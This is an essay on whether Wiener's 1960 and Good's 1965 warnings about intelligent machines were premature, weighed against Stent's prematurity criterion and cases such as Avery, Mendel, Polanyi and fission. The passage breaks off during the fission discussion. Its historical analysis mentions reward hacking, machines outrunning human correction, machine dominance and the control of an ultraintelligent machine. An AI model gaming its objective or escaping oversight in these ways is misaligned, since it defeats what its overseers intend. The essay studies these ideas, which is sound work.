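# Were early warnings about intelligent machines premature? Stent's and Barber's accounts applied to Wiener and Good

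## What did Wiener and Good warn of?

The mathematicians Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good published two of the earliest scientific warnings about intelligent machines, in 1960 and 1965 respectively. Wiener argued that a machine that learns can act in ways its makers neither foresee nor stop in time. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person would design even cleverer machines, and that people would then depend on its being docile. For decades afterward, hardly anyone in computing worked on these problems, but many artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers now cite both men as forerunners.

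Two accounts of how science treats new ideas might explain the delay. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent proposed in 1972 that some discoveries are premature, meaning that no short chain of reasoning links them to what a field already accepts. The sociologist Bernard Barber argued in 1961 that scientists themselves often resist new ideas. Applying either account to Wiener and Good requires knowing what they claimed, which was much more than the one or two sentences that later writers usually quote.

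### The two authors

Wiener (1894–1964) earned a doctorate at Harvard at 18 and taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1919. He gave the name cybernetics to the study of communication and control in machines and living things, and his 1948 book of that title made him famous well outside mathematics. In February 1964, the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?* introduced him as one of the world's "foremost computer experts" and noted that he had just received the National Medal of Science at the White House.

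Good (1916–2009) was a British statistician. In 1941 he joined Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, where he worked on German naval ciphers with Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science. After the war he researched early computers at Manchester, and by 1965 he held posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. The novelist Samuel Butler had warned about machines before either Wiener or Good. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, he predicted that machines would come to rule over people. Turing repeated the prediction in 1951, citing Butler.

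### Programs that learn

A computer program is a list of instructions that a machine carries out. In an ordinary program, the programmer fixes every rule in advance. A learning program also contains instructions for changing some of its own numbers based on results.

In *God and Golem, Inc.*, which he finished in August 1963, Wiener defined learning in a way that still applies. A system turns incoming messages into outgoing ones by some rule, and someone supplies a "criterion of merit" for how well it performs. The system learns if it adjusts the rule to do better by that criterion. Researchers today would call the numerical form of such a criterion a reward function, the score that training pushes a system to raise. For a game, the score can be as simple as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

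Wiener's main example was a program for checkers (draughts) by Arthur Samuel of IBM. A simple program of this kind looks at each legal move and measures a few features of the position that would result, such as pieces gained or lost and freedom to move. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

figure of merit = w₁ × (pieces gained) + w₂ × (mobility gained) + …

The machine then plays the move with the highest score. If its weights are fixed, an opponent soon finds its play rigid. A learning version stops from time to time to review the record of past games and look for weights that would have matched the won games better than the lost ones.

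In an example with invented numbers, the program gives pieces a weight of 5 and mobility a weight of 1. Move A wins a piece but loses three units of mobility, so it scores 5 − 3 = 2. Move B wins nothing but adds three units of mobility, so it scores 3, and the program plays B. If the record of lost games then raises the weight on pieces to 8, move A scores 8 − 3 = 5, move B still scores 3, and the program plays A. The preference for A came from the record of lost games, without any instruction from the programmer to prefer it. The programmer chose the features and the goal of winning, and training does not change that goal.

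### Wiener's article of 1960

Wiener (1960) set out his warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a four-page article in the 6 May issue of *Science*. He had adapted it from a lecture he gave on 27 December 1959 to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. He rejected as false the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Many people concluded from this belief that a machine must always stay open to human correction, and so they laughed off Butler. Wiener thought this conclusion dangerous. The article runs its arguments together, but it makes four claims that can be judged separately.

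Wiener began from the checkers program. He reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such a machine could beat the person who had programmed it, and that it showed originality in its tactics and in the detailed weighting of its strategy. Learning machines, then, find strategies that their makers did not foresee (the unforeseen-strategy claim). Wiener took this to mean that the machine had escaped the "completely effective control" of its maker. Samuel (1981) was still disputing that conclusion two decades later. Wiener also reported that the program was clumsy in the endgame, because it applied one strategy at every stage, and that the chess programs of the day played only like fair amateurs. In the 1964 interview he added that the checkers program beat its inventor only until the inventor learned a little more about checkers.

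Wiener next claimed that people may understand a fast machine too late to intervene (the lag claim), though he granted that they can eventually understand any machine they build. A driver with slow senses and muscles may hit the wall before he reacts. Wiener drew a parallel with ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but he cannot stand up because his nerves do not signal where his limbs are. Similarly, an operator with a working off switch may lack the information he needs to know when to use it. Wiener noted that speed alone can cause this problem, even if the machine is no more intelligent than its operators.

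Later writers on AI quote the wrong-purpose claim most. A machine pursues the purpose put into it, which may differ from the purpose we want. Wiener's most serious example was a learning machine that would choose when to launch a nuclear war. Its designers would have to train it on war games, because enough experience of real wars to learn from would probably leave humanity "already wiped out". If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country actually wanted, the machine might produce a policy that won on points but sacrificed national survival. His more ordinary example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It can bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. This can happen even if the factory does not learn. Researchers now use the term reward hacking for cases where a learning system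 raises its score in a way that defeats the purpose behind the score.

Wiener compared such machines to the magic of folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener's moral was that we should make sure a machine has "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

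People who quote that sentence often leave out its condition. Wiener was writing about machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that nobody can interfere once they have started. Where people can still step in, a wrong purpose is a nuisance they can correct. The bottle factory ruins its owner because the target is wrong and because he finds out half a year late. Wiener's claim about wrong purposes is separate from his claim about lag, but most of the danger in his article comes from the two together.

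Wiener's last claim, the dominance claim, was that machines could end up in charge of people. An owner wants a slave to be intelligent, so as to be useful, and also obedient, but Wiener held that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He pictured the learned Greek slave who in practice ran the affairs of a duller Roman master. As machines become more capable, he wrote, the dominance of the machine that Butler foresaw "comes nearer and nearer". He hedged the claim, however, and expected the human brain to keep the advantage at some level of reasoning "for a long time at least". Asked in a 1964 interview whether machines might come to learn more than people, he answered that they certainly did not yet and would not for a long time, if ever. Robots taking over the earth were science fiction, he said, unless people got into the habit of leaving everything to the machine.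 The interview is somewhat at odds with the slavery argument, because it makes the danger depend mostly on human laziness, whereas in the earlier argument the danger grows with the machine's ability, more or less whatever the owner does.

### Good's chapter of 1965

Good (1965) wrote at much greater length in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a chapter in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*. The chapter grew out of two talks, given at a Los Angeles conference on biocommunications in October 1962 and an engineering meeting in January 1963. Most of it is about the brain, memory and meaning, and the argument that made it famous takes up about a page. It is an odd warning, because Good wanted people to build the machine. The chapter opens with the sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good came to a darker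 view late in life.

Good's first claim was that people could build an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He offered no blueprint, but he expected the machine to contain a very large artificial neural network, a mass of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. He thought such a network could learn language much as a child does, through reward and punishment. He roughly estimated that the human cerebral cortex has about five billion neurons, and that simulating a whole brain might cost a hundred billion dollars at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He was sure that large computers would reach a billion pulses per second by about 1980, but because the brain does far more things at once than any computer of his day, he expected the machine to need millions of units working in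 parallel. He concluded that it was "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century, but none did.

Good used this definition to argue that an intelligence explosion would follow. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at all such activities, so it can design better machines than people can. Those machines can design still better ones, and human intelligence would be "left far behind". In *The Singularity*, a later analysis of the idea, the philosopher David Chalmers credits the basic argument to this passage.

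Good dealt with two objections. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but replied that if engineers could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent machine for about twice the cost. This step is crucial to his argument because it makes the gap between human ability and far greater ability small and cheap to cross, but Good called it only "fairly probable". The other objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. Good answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

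Good put his actual warning in a subordinate clause. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is peculiar because the instructions for controlling the machine are to come from the machine itself. Good did not go on to explain how anyone would make the machine docile, and he left the condition out when he repeated the phrase about the last invention in his conclusions.

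He was not sure the outcome would be good. An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and Good valued the ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". He thought the human race might survive indefinitely with the machine's help, or might become redundant. He found it curious that writers outside science fiction so rarely made his point about the last invention, and added that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously.

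### The decades that followed

Wiener published his warning in *Science*, one of the most widely read journals in the world, and Good published his in *Advances in Computers*, a respectable place for a technical survey. Wiener had founded cybernetics and Good had worked with Turing, yet no research programme in computing grew out of either text for a long time. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey of work on making AI systems pursue what people intend, traces the concern to Wiener's article and then reports "essentially no research" for decades. The reading list in *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, runs from Butler through Turing and Wiener to Good, and the next entry dates from 2001. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) attributes the lack of research to a belief among researchers that any such risk was far off. Some histories omit both men. *Mind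 the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), for example, starts its sketch of the field with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machine superintelligence from around the turn of the century.

These are passing remarks in technical papers, so they are only limited evidence. The silence was also not complete. In the summer of 1991, for instance, *Controlling Super-Intelligent Machines* (1991), published in the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Association's magazine, asked how people could control a machine much more intelligent than themselves. The surveys do support the conclusion that such pieces stayed isolated and that for decades no body of researchers made the problem their work.

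Wiener and Good made seven claims between them, with very uneven support, so a single explanation of the whole delay may not fit them all. Wiener supported his claim about unforeseen strategies with a program that was running at IBM, and his claim about dominance with an analogy to Roman slavery. Good deduced his intelligence explosion from a definition, but his case for building the machine at all rests on guesses about neurons and prices. A programmer in 1960 could have tested the claim about strategies by playing checkers, but nobody could have tested the explosion.

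The truth of one claim also doesn't settle the others. A factory can ruin its owner without any machine dominating mankind, and an intelligence explosion could happen with machines that stay docile. Good's missed date counts against his forecast, and perhaps against his estimates of what a brain would cost to copy. It has little bearing on whether a machine that surpassed every human designer would design a better one.

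## What makes a discovery premature?

Calling an idea ahead of its time can mean only that people ignored it. Stent wanted a test that did not depend on how people received the idea. In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery*, a 1972 article for *Scientific American*, he called a discovery premature when its implications "cannot be connected by a series of simple logical steps" to canonical knowledge, his term for what scientists generally accept at the time.

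Stent came to the question because a microbiologist wrote to the editor to complain that his short history of molecular genetics, published in 1966, did not mention Oswald Avery. Avery's group at the Rockefeller Institute had reported in 1944 that DNA can carry a hereditary trait from one bacterium to another. Stent replied that he should have mentioned Avery, but that molecular genetics had not grown out of Avery's proof. Geneticists had heard of the proof and did not mistrust it, but they could not do much with it. Stent counted himself among them, since he had joined a leading group of virus researchers in 1948 and had failed to see what Avery's result implied.

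### Avery's experiment and what followed it

Avery's group worked on pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia. The virulent strain has a smooth capsule that protects it from its host's defences. A mutant strain can no longer make the capsule and is fairly harmless. In 1928 the bacteriologist Frederick Griffith had discovered that material from dead virulent bacteria could turn some of the harmless ones virulent, and that the change was hereditary. Avery and his colleagues spent years purifying the active ingredient and concluded that it was very probably DNA. In 1946 they reported that an enzyme that breaks down DNA quickly destroyed the effect, while enzymes that break down protein left it intact.

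Chemists' beliefs about DNA made this conclusion almost inconceivable. DNA contains four kinds of unit, called nucleotides. Until well into the 1930s, most chemists thought that a DNA molecule was a single set of four, one of each kind. When later measurements showed that the molecule was at least a thousand times heavier, they assumed that the set of four repeated in the same order along the whole chain. On this view DNA, like starch or cellulose, would be the same in every organism, so it could not be what makes one organism differ from another.

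If the four units can stand in any order, a chain of ten units has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible orders. But if one block of four repeats without variation, a chain of a given length has only one possible order, so it cannot carry any information. Geneticists therefore assumed that the proteins in the chromosomes, which vary a great deal, carried the hereditary information. Avery saw the problem and wrote that if others confirmed his results, nucleic acids must have a biological specificity whose chemical basis was "as yet undetermined".

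Stent argued that geneticists made little of Avery's result, citing the essays from a 1950 symposium for the fiftieth anniversary of genetics. By his count, only one of the 20 essayists gave Avery more than a passing mention, and that essayist, Avery's Rockefeller Institute colleague Alfred Mirsky, doubted that the active substance was pure DNA. H. J. Muller, then the leading theorist of the gene, wrote about what genes are and mentioned neither Avery nor DNA. The geneticist Bentley Glass granted the point, though his paper *The Long Neglect of Genetic Discoveries and the Criterion of Prematurity* (1974) quotes a passage in which Stent puts the number of essays at 26.

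Two later results changed the situation in different ways. The first came from Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist at Columbia University. If the same block of four nucleotides repeats down the whole chain, each kind must make up exactly a quarter of it. By 1950 Chargaff had measured the proportions and found that they need not be equal and that they differ between species. This refuted the repeating block and removed the obstacle to Avery's claim. But it gave no positive reason to believe the claim, since a molecule can vary between species without having anything to do with heredity.

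The positive reason came in 1952 from Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, who studied a virus that infects bacteria. An infected bacterium produces new viruses, so whatever the virus puts into the cell must include the hereditary instructions. Hershey and Chase found that at least 80 percent of the viral DNA entered the cell, while at least 80 percent of the viral protein stayed outside. Their experiment supplied a second route from what geneticists already accepted to the conclusion that genes consist of DNA. Stent describes the effect as immediate and dramatic. Within months people were speculating about a genetic code, and James Watson and Francis Crick set out to find the structure of DNA.

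The 1952 experiment was not obviously cleaner than Avery's. Up to a fifth of the viral protein could have entered the cell, whereas Avery's critics had worried about a trace of protein in his extract. If evidence alone had determined how the experiments were received, Avery should have done about as well as Hershey and Chase. The difference in reception makes more sense if Chargaff's measurements had already removed the main reason for disbelief. This supports Stent's view that the state of canonical knowledge mattered, and suggests that the link might have persuaded far fewer people if it had come while that obstacle remained.

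### Mendel and Polanyi

Each of Stent's other historical cases shows one of these jobs more or less on its own. Gregor Mendel crossed varieties of peas and concluded in 1865 that parents pass on traits in discrete units. Hardly anyone used the result for 35 years. Nothing in the anatomy or physiology of the 1860s corresponded to such units, and biologists did not reason with statistics as Mendel did. By 1900, biologists had discovered chromosomes and watched them divide. These visible structures behaved as Mendel's units should, which supplied the link he had lacked. Statistics had also become ordinary in biology.

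Glass accepted this case but thought something else had also delayed the acceptance of Mendel's work. The botanist Carl von Nägeli, who corresponded with Mendel, cared mainly about crosses between species, because the main question at the time was how species originate. Simple ratios from varieties of garden pea looked like a special case. In 1900 three botanists independently showed that the same rules held for many traits in several species, and acceptance came quickly. Glass therefore proposed adding lack of generality to Stent's criterion. A claim can connect to accepted knowledge about peas and still seem irrelevant to anything else.

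The chemist Michael Polanyi described a case from his own career. Between 1914 and 1916 he published a theory of adsorption, the process by which gas molecules stick to a solid surface. He assumed that the pull on each molecule depends only on its position, not on other gas molecules nearby. Polanyi had strong experimental evidence, but physicists had just discovered how much of the structure of matter depends on electrical forces. If electrical forces hold the gas to the surface, the gas molecules should also act on one another, which would make Polanyi's assumption false.

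The leading authorities thought the theory ridiculous. Polanyi believed that continuing to defend it without also publishing more acceptable work would have ended his career. The theory also had an established competitor, proposed by the American chemist Irving Langmuir. According to *The Advantage and Disadvantage of Peripheral Ignorance* (2010), a history of the dispute, Polanyi worked out his theory in Hungary without having heard of Langmuir's. He later had to defend it in Germany before experts who included Albert Einstein.

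In the 1930s a new theory explained the cohesion of molecules by quantum-mechanical resonance, which made the behaviour Polanyi had measured conceivable. Yet chemists rediscovered Polanyi's theory only in the 1950s. Stent says the authorities had dismissed it so thoroughly that nobody reconsidered it. His criterion can explain the rejection of 1916 but not the last twenty years of delay. The theory's bad reputation seems to explain those years better, which is closer to Barber's idea of resistance.

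### Claims that are premature now

Stent held that the criterion can identify premature ideas in the present, not only in hindsight, and gave two examples from his own day. The first was memory transfer. From about 1960, experimental psychologists reported that untrained animals acquired the memory of a task after being injected with or fed tissue extract from trained animals. Other researchers had trouble repeating the experiments. Stent was interested in how few neurophysiologists tried, although a true result would have been enormously important. He thought this was because no chain of reasonable inferences led from what they knew about the organisation of the brain to memories stored in molecules of protein or nucleic acid, which made the theory premature "whether true or false".

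Stent's other example was extrasensory perception (ESP). In the summer of 1948 he overheard a heated argument about it between Salvador Luria, later a leading molecular biologist, and R. E. Roberts of the Carnegie Institution. Roberts wanted to test whether a mind could disturb the random scatter of a beam of molecules. Luria refused to discuss something so plainly incompatible with elementary physics. Stent felt at the time that both men were right, but he understood why only years later, when he read a review by his Berkeley colleague C. West Churchman.

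Churchman pointed out that ESP researchers had faced more scrutiny than anyone else in psychology, and that scientists had accepted many other phenomena on much weaker statistics. But more data would not help. Until someone has a hypothesis about how ESP might work, nobody can tell which observations only ESP could explain. Stent concluded that Roberts would have wasted his time, because even a successful experiment would have been premature until someone connected ESP with, say, electromagnetic radiation and neurophysiology.

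These examples show that a claim can be premature without being true. If memory transfer does not happen, the theory was still premature in 1972, but it was never a discovery, so Stent's word "discovery" is awkward for his own purposes. Ernest Hook, a public health professor at Berkeley, fixed this in *Scientific Dissent* (Hook, 2021) by applying the term to any scientific "claim or hypothesis", which he measures against accepted knowledge "in a field". Stent and Polanyi both thought that scientists are generally right to ignore premature claims, but one can use the criterion without agreeing.

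### Unconnected or contradicted

The phrase "cannot be connected" covers two situations. Mendel's units had no counterpart in the biology of 1865, but they contradicted nothing that biologists firmly believed. Polanyi's assumption contradicted what physicists had just learned about electrical forces. Strictly speaking, a short series of logical steps did connect his theory to canonical knowledge, but those steps led to the conclusion that the theory was false.

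Stent lumped the two together because of his theory of the mind. He was drawn to structuralism, the view that the mind receives only data it has already sorted into patterns. A scientist's patterns include the canonical knowledge of the field. Stent argued that results that fit no existing pattern are a dead end and that "in the last analysis they remain meaningless". This fairly describes how plant breeders might have seen Mendel's ratios, but it does not fit Polanyi, whose critics understood him well enough to say which of his assumptions they thought was wrong.

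The two kinds of claim need different remedies. Someone has to link an unconnected claim to accepted knowledge. When a claim contradicts accepted knowledge, more evidence for it may do little good until someone resolves the conflict, as Polanyi found with his experiments. Avery's claim needed both remedies. The usual responses also differ. Biologists hardly mentioned Mendel, but physicists and chemists argued with Polanyi and laughed at him. A historian who finds silence should therefore look first for a missing link, and one who finds ridicule should look for an accepted belief that conflicts with the claim.

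Obstacles can also appear after a claim has been made. Friedrich Miescher discovered DNA in 1869, and Glass recounts that in 1896 the cell biologist E. B. Wilson was tempted to see nucleic acid as the "formative centre" of the cell. By 1925 Wilson had dropped the idea because nucleic acids had come to seem remarkably uniform. The claim that DNA carries heredity was thus easier to connect to canonical knowledge in 1896 than in 1925. Knowledge moved away from the claim before catching up with it, although the word "premature" suggests only the catching up.

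### Accepted by whom?

Stent wrote as if all scientists shared one body of canonical knowledge. Avery's case shows why Hook added the words "in a field". Avery and his colleagues were microbiologists and clinicians, and according to Hook other microbiologists soon repeated the work in other species of bacteria. The man who wrote to complain about Stent's history was also a microbiologist, and he said he remembered the excitement when Avery's paper appeared. Protein chemists objected that a little protein might have contaminated the extract. Most geneticists worked on higher organisms such as flies and had no training in biochemistry, so they could not judge this objection. They continued their own work without accepting or rejecting the claim.

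Glass, who attended the 1946 Cold Spring Harbor symposium where Avery's group presented a paper, also remembered the work. He testified that the audience received the paper with great interest and discussed it widely. They had specific reservations, one being that transforming the bacteria might require only one gene, so even a very small protein impurity could be responsible. It was also not yet clear that bacteria had genes like those of plants and animals. By the next symposium on the subject, in 1951, researchers had purified the extract further, transferred penicillin resistance by the same method, and reported transformation in another species. Hershey and Chase took part in the discussions at these meetings. Glass concluded that eight years from Avery's paper to the decisive experiment was rapid progress, and that Avery's work did not belong with the long-neglected discoveries.

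At least one geneticist, Joshua Lederberg, built on Avery's result within two years, which is further evidence for Glass's side. In *Postmature scientific discovery?*, written with the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman, Lederberg recalled that he heard about Avery's work from Mirsky while he was a student at Columbia and promptly read the paper (Zuckerman and Lederberg, 1986). It sharpened his interest in how bacteria reproduce, and by 1946 he had shown that they can exchange genes.

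Stent and Glass disagree less than they seem to, because they drew their evidence from different groups. Stent used an anniversary volume by eminent geneticists, and Glass used meetings of a small new specialty that worked on microbes. Avery's claim may well have been premature for most of Stent's geneticists but not for Glass's microbe specialists. Elihu Gerson explains prematurity entirely by the relation between groups. In the title of his chapter for *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, Hook's edited volume on Stent's idea, he describes premature discovery as a "failure of intersection among social worlds". Whether or not that holds as a general theory, anyone who calls a claim premature has to specify the field as well as the date.

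### How many steps are simple?

Stent gave no limit on the number of steps, and did not define a simple one. Avery's argument suggests that the number is not what counts. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An extract gives harmless bacteria a new hereditary trait.
2. The active part of the extract is DNA.
3. Genes determine hereditary traits, in bacteria as elsewhere.
4. So at least one bacterial gene consists of DNA.
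5. What is true of this gene is true of genes in general.

Any geneticist of the 1940s could have followed this argument quickly, but many did not accept some of its steps. Protein chemists disputed the second, doubts about whether bacteria had genes affected the third, and Glass thought the fifth was the slowest to win acceptance. The belief that DNA is uniform lay behind all these doubts, and it made the conclusion look absurd even to people with no particular objection to any step.

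Simplicity also depends on training. Mendel's argument from ratios required statistical reasoning that was unfamiliar to biologists in 1865 but routine by 1900. Asking which steps researchers in a field would have rejected at a given date, and what finding would have led them to accept each one, is therefore more useful than asking whether the chain of steps was short. Those questions usually have answers that can be checked, whereas nobody can say how many steps a short chain may have.

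### Is it more than hindsight?

Zuckerman and Lederberg wrote that scholars can recognise prematurity only in retrospect, which contradicts Stent directly. Part of the disagreement is over what "premature" means. Zuckerman and Lederberg call a discovery premature if scientists fail to attend to it in time, and they allow many causes, including an obscure author, an obscure journal and conflict with religious or political doctrine. On that definition, one has to wait to see whether a discovery was premature. Stent's criterion picks out a single cause, a missing link to accepted knowledge, and documents from the period can show whether it was present. Wilson's textbook of 1925 described nucleic acids as uniform, and Avery's paper of 1944 stated that the chemical basis of their biological specificity was unknown, so a historian can see that the link was missing without knowing about the double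 helix.

Stent also had some reason to set aside other explanations for neglect. His correspondent had blamed Avery's modesty, and others had blamed Mendel's remote monastery. But geneticists knew about Avery's work, and Glass showed that the journal that published Mendel circulated quite widely and that two botanists had cited his papers by 1881. The physician Archibald Garrod was famous, and in a distinguished lecture series in 1908 he traced several inherited disorders to missing enzymes, yet geneticists made almost nothing of the idea for over thirty years.

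Stent first called Avery's work premature because nobody appreciated it, and looked for the missing link afterwards. Searching neglected claims for missing links will nearly always turn some up, because most new claims lack a few links. To show that missing links cause neglect, one would have to compare claims that have missing links with claims that have none, which a list of famous neglected discoveries does not allow.

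Premature claims are not always neglected. In 1989 the electrochemist Martin Fleischmann announced nuclear fusion at ordinary temperatures, which accepted physics gave no reason to expect. Hook notes that the claim received immense attention and that many laboratories tried to reproduce it, nearly all unsuccessfully. Cold fusion promised vast amounts of cheap energy, and a large enough potential benefit can apparently lead people to check a claim they cannot connect to what they know.

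In *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, Hook (2002) brought together scientists, historians and philosophers to examine Stent's thesis, and Stent contributed comments of his own. The historian of science Stephen Brush, endorsing the book for its publisher, wrote that the exchange had not produced agreement about prematurity. Several contributors express doubts in their chapter titles. Mary Jo Nye asks "How Premature?" of Polanyi's adsorption theory, and Nathaniel Comfort asks whether Barbara McClintock's theory of controlling elements, which concerned genes in maize, was a "premature discovery or stillborn theory". Comfort's question is hard to answer before the outcome is known, because a theory that will eventually connect to accepted knowledge can for decades look exactly like one that never will. Stent's criterion does not distinguish the two, and was not meant to. It can establish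 that a claim was premature in 1972, but not that it deserved a better hearing.

### Postmature discoveries and delayed recognition

Zuckerman and Lederberg also described the opposite of a premature discovery. They called a discovery postmature if scientists could have made it earlier with the methods they had, and would have understood it and appreciated its implications. In such a case, the connections that a premature claim lacks are already available, but nobody has made the claim.

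Their example was Lederberg's own discovery, made with Edward Tatum in 1946, that bacteria can recombine their genes in a form of sexual reproduction. By their account, the experiment was technically feasible by 1908. Bacteriologists did not try it because they had believed since the 1870s that bacteria reproduce only by splitting in two. Bacteriologists also attributed any apparent variation to contaminated cultures, which discredited such experiments. Geneticists preferred larger organisms whose offspring they could easily observe, so neither field took up the problem.

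Postmaturity is harder to establish than prematurity, because it depends on a guess about what would have happened. A correspondent at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (1987) wrote to Zuckerman that Sherman and a co-author had published "Attempts to Reveal Sex in Bacteria" in 1937, using methods and concepts close to the ones that later worked. If so, someone had thought of the problem, tried it and failed. Zuckerman and Lederberg themselves report that the techniques of 1946 reveal recombination in only about 5 percent of *E. coli* strains, so an earlier experimenter with the right question might also have needed luck.

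Delayed recognition differs from both because it is only a pattern over time, in which a publication gets little use for years and then a great deal. Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, calls such a publication a sleeping beauty and finds a continuous range from mild to extreme cases.

Ke and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, measure the delay with a "beauty coefficient", B. They plot a paper's citations per year and draw a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its best year. For each year t up to the best one, they subtract the actual citations, cₜ, from the line's height, ℓₜ, divide the result by cₜ (or by 1 if cₜ is 0), and add up the results: B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ). Suppose a paper gets no citations from year 0 to year 9 and then 10 in year 10. The line rises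 by one citation a year, so B = 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45. A paper whose citations climb steadily by one a year to the same peak scores 0. The formula needs no arbitrary definition of how long a paper must sleep, but as *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) notes, users still have to choose how high a score counts. And since B depends only on citation counts, it cannot show why a paper slept. Mendel's paper would score the same whether biologists passed over it because they didn't yet know about chromosomes or because they never read it. Avery's paper might not score high, because people discussed it from the start.

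## Can a warning be premature?

Stent wrote about discoveries, but a warning is a forecast that a certain harm will follow if people do one thing, joined to a call to do something else. One could therefore object that his criterion does not apply to Wiener or Good. A discovery concerns something that is already the case, and other scientists can repeat the experiment behind it, but nobody can experiment on a machine that does not exist. If people heed a warning, the harm may never happen, and then they cannot check the forecast either.

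A warning also calls for action, and facts alone cannot prove that people ought to act. In 1896 the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the earth by 5–6°C. According to the American Institute of Physics' *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026), a history of the subject, this did not sound like a bad idea in Sweden's cold climate. The chemist Walter Nernst fantasised about setting fire to useless coal seams to warm the climate. Someone who dreaded a warmer world could accept Arrhenius's calculation and advise people to prevent the warming.

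Hook's rewording extends the criterion to any claim or hypothesis. This answers most of the objection, because a conditional forecast is a claim. Long before anyone doubles the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, physicists can ask whether accepted physics implies that doubling it would warm the earth. But the criterion still cannot test the value judgment in the advice, only the factual question of whether the recommended action would achieve its purpose.

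### The parts of a warning

A warning usually contains several claims, each of which may or may not connect to what a field accepts:

- The mechanism is how the harm would come about. For carbon dioxide, the gas lets sunlight in and absorbs heat on its way out.
- Feasibility is whether the thing feared can happen at all. People might be unable to add enough gas to make a difference.
- Timing is when it would happen. At the rate people burned coal in 1896, Arrhenius expected the doubling to take about three thousand years.
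- The advice is what to do about it, which depends on the other parts and also on what people want.

A reader can accept the first two claims and still do nothing because of the third. Calling the whole warning premature therefore doesn't show which part people could not connect to accepted knowledge. Two scientific claims from the 1930s show how differently people can respond to the parts of one argument. Neither is a complete warning, but historians know in detail what obstacles each one faced.

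### Ida Noddack and nuclear fission

In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons. Uranium was the heaviest known element, with atomic number 92 (the number of protons in its nucleus). The group found several new radioactive substances. One of them matched none of the elements from 86 to 92, so they concluded that they had made element 93 or a heavier one.

Ida Noddack, a German chemist who had helped discover the element rhenium, objected that Fermi's group had not excluded the other known elements. The group had separated the substance by making it settle out of solution with manganese dioxide. According to the German Chemical Society (GDCh), Noddack showed by experiment that many elements of medium weight settle out in the same way. She then suggested that the uranium nucleus might break into several large pieces. Holden (1989) points out in *A Brief History of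 the Delayed Discovery of Nuclear Fission* that she never tested this. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein adds in *On the Discovery of Fission*, published in Inference, that she gave no mechanism and did not consider whether the energy would balance.

Physicists had a strong reason to think she was wrong. In every nuclear reaction they knew, the nucleus emitted nothing heavier than an alpha particle, which carries two charges. George Gamow's 1928 theory seemed to explain why. Two positively charged pieces of a nucleus must get through an energy barrier to separate, and their chance of doing so falls exponentially as the product of their charges rises. That product is 2 × 90 = 180 for an alpha particle leaving uranium, but 46 × 46 = 2,116 for two equal halves. Pearson (2015) reports in *On the belated discovery of fission* that, on this theory, an even split is only 10⁻⁴⁵³ times as probable as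 the release of an alpha particle.

Noddack's suggestion that the nucleus might break into large pieces was therefore premature for nuclear physicists in 1934, and it contradicted what they accepted rather than merely lacking a link to it. The chemist Otto Hahn later wrote that nobody took her objection seriously because it seemed to oppose "all physical views of nuclear physics". Hahn had quarrelled with Noddack over credit for fission and had reason to excuse himself, but an earlier paper supports his account. Meitner and Frisch wrote in *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons* (1939) that physicists had considered the formation of much lighter elements before but had always rejected it "for physical reasons".

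Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch resolved the contradiction. In December 1938 Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had shown that bombarded uranium contains barium, element 56. Meitner and Frisch explained this by treating the nucleus as a drop of liquid, a model that Stuewer, in *The Meitner-Frisch Interpretation of Nuclear Fission*, traces to Gamow in 1928. Surface tension holds the drop together, while the electric charge in the nucleus pushes it apart. Meitner and Frisch estimated that the two would cancel at an atomic number of about 100, so uranium is barely stable. In 1936 Niels Bohr had proposed that a captured neutron shares its energy among all the particles in the nucleus. That energy could make the drop wobble until it split in two, and the pieces would not have to get through Gamow's barrier. Within about two weeks Frisch had detected the fragments.

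One link was available in 1934, when physicists already knew, at least qualitatively, that medium-weight nuclei are more tightly bound than heavy ones. This implies that splitting uranium would release energy, and Pearson finds it remarkable that Fermi apparently never considered it. The difference in binding would have shown that fission was energetically possible, but not how the fragments could get past the barrier.

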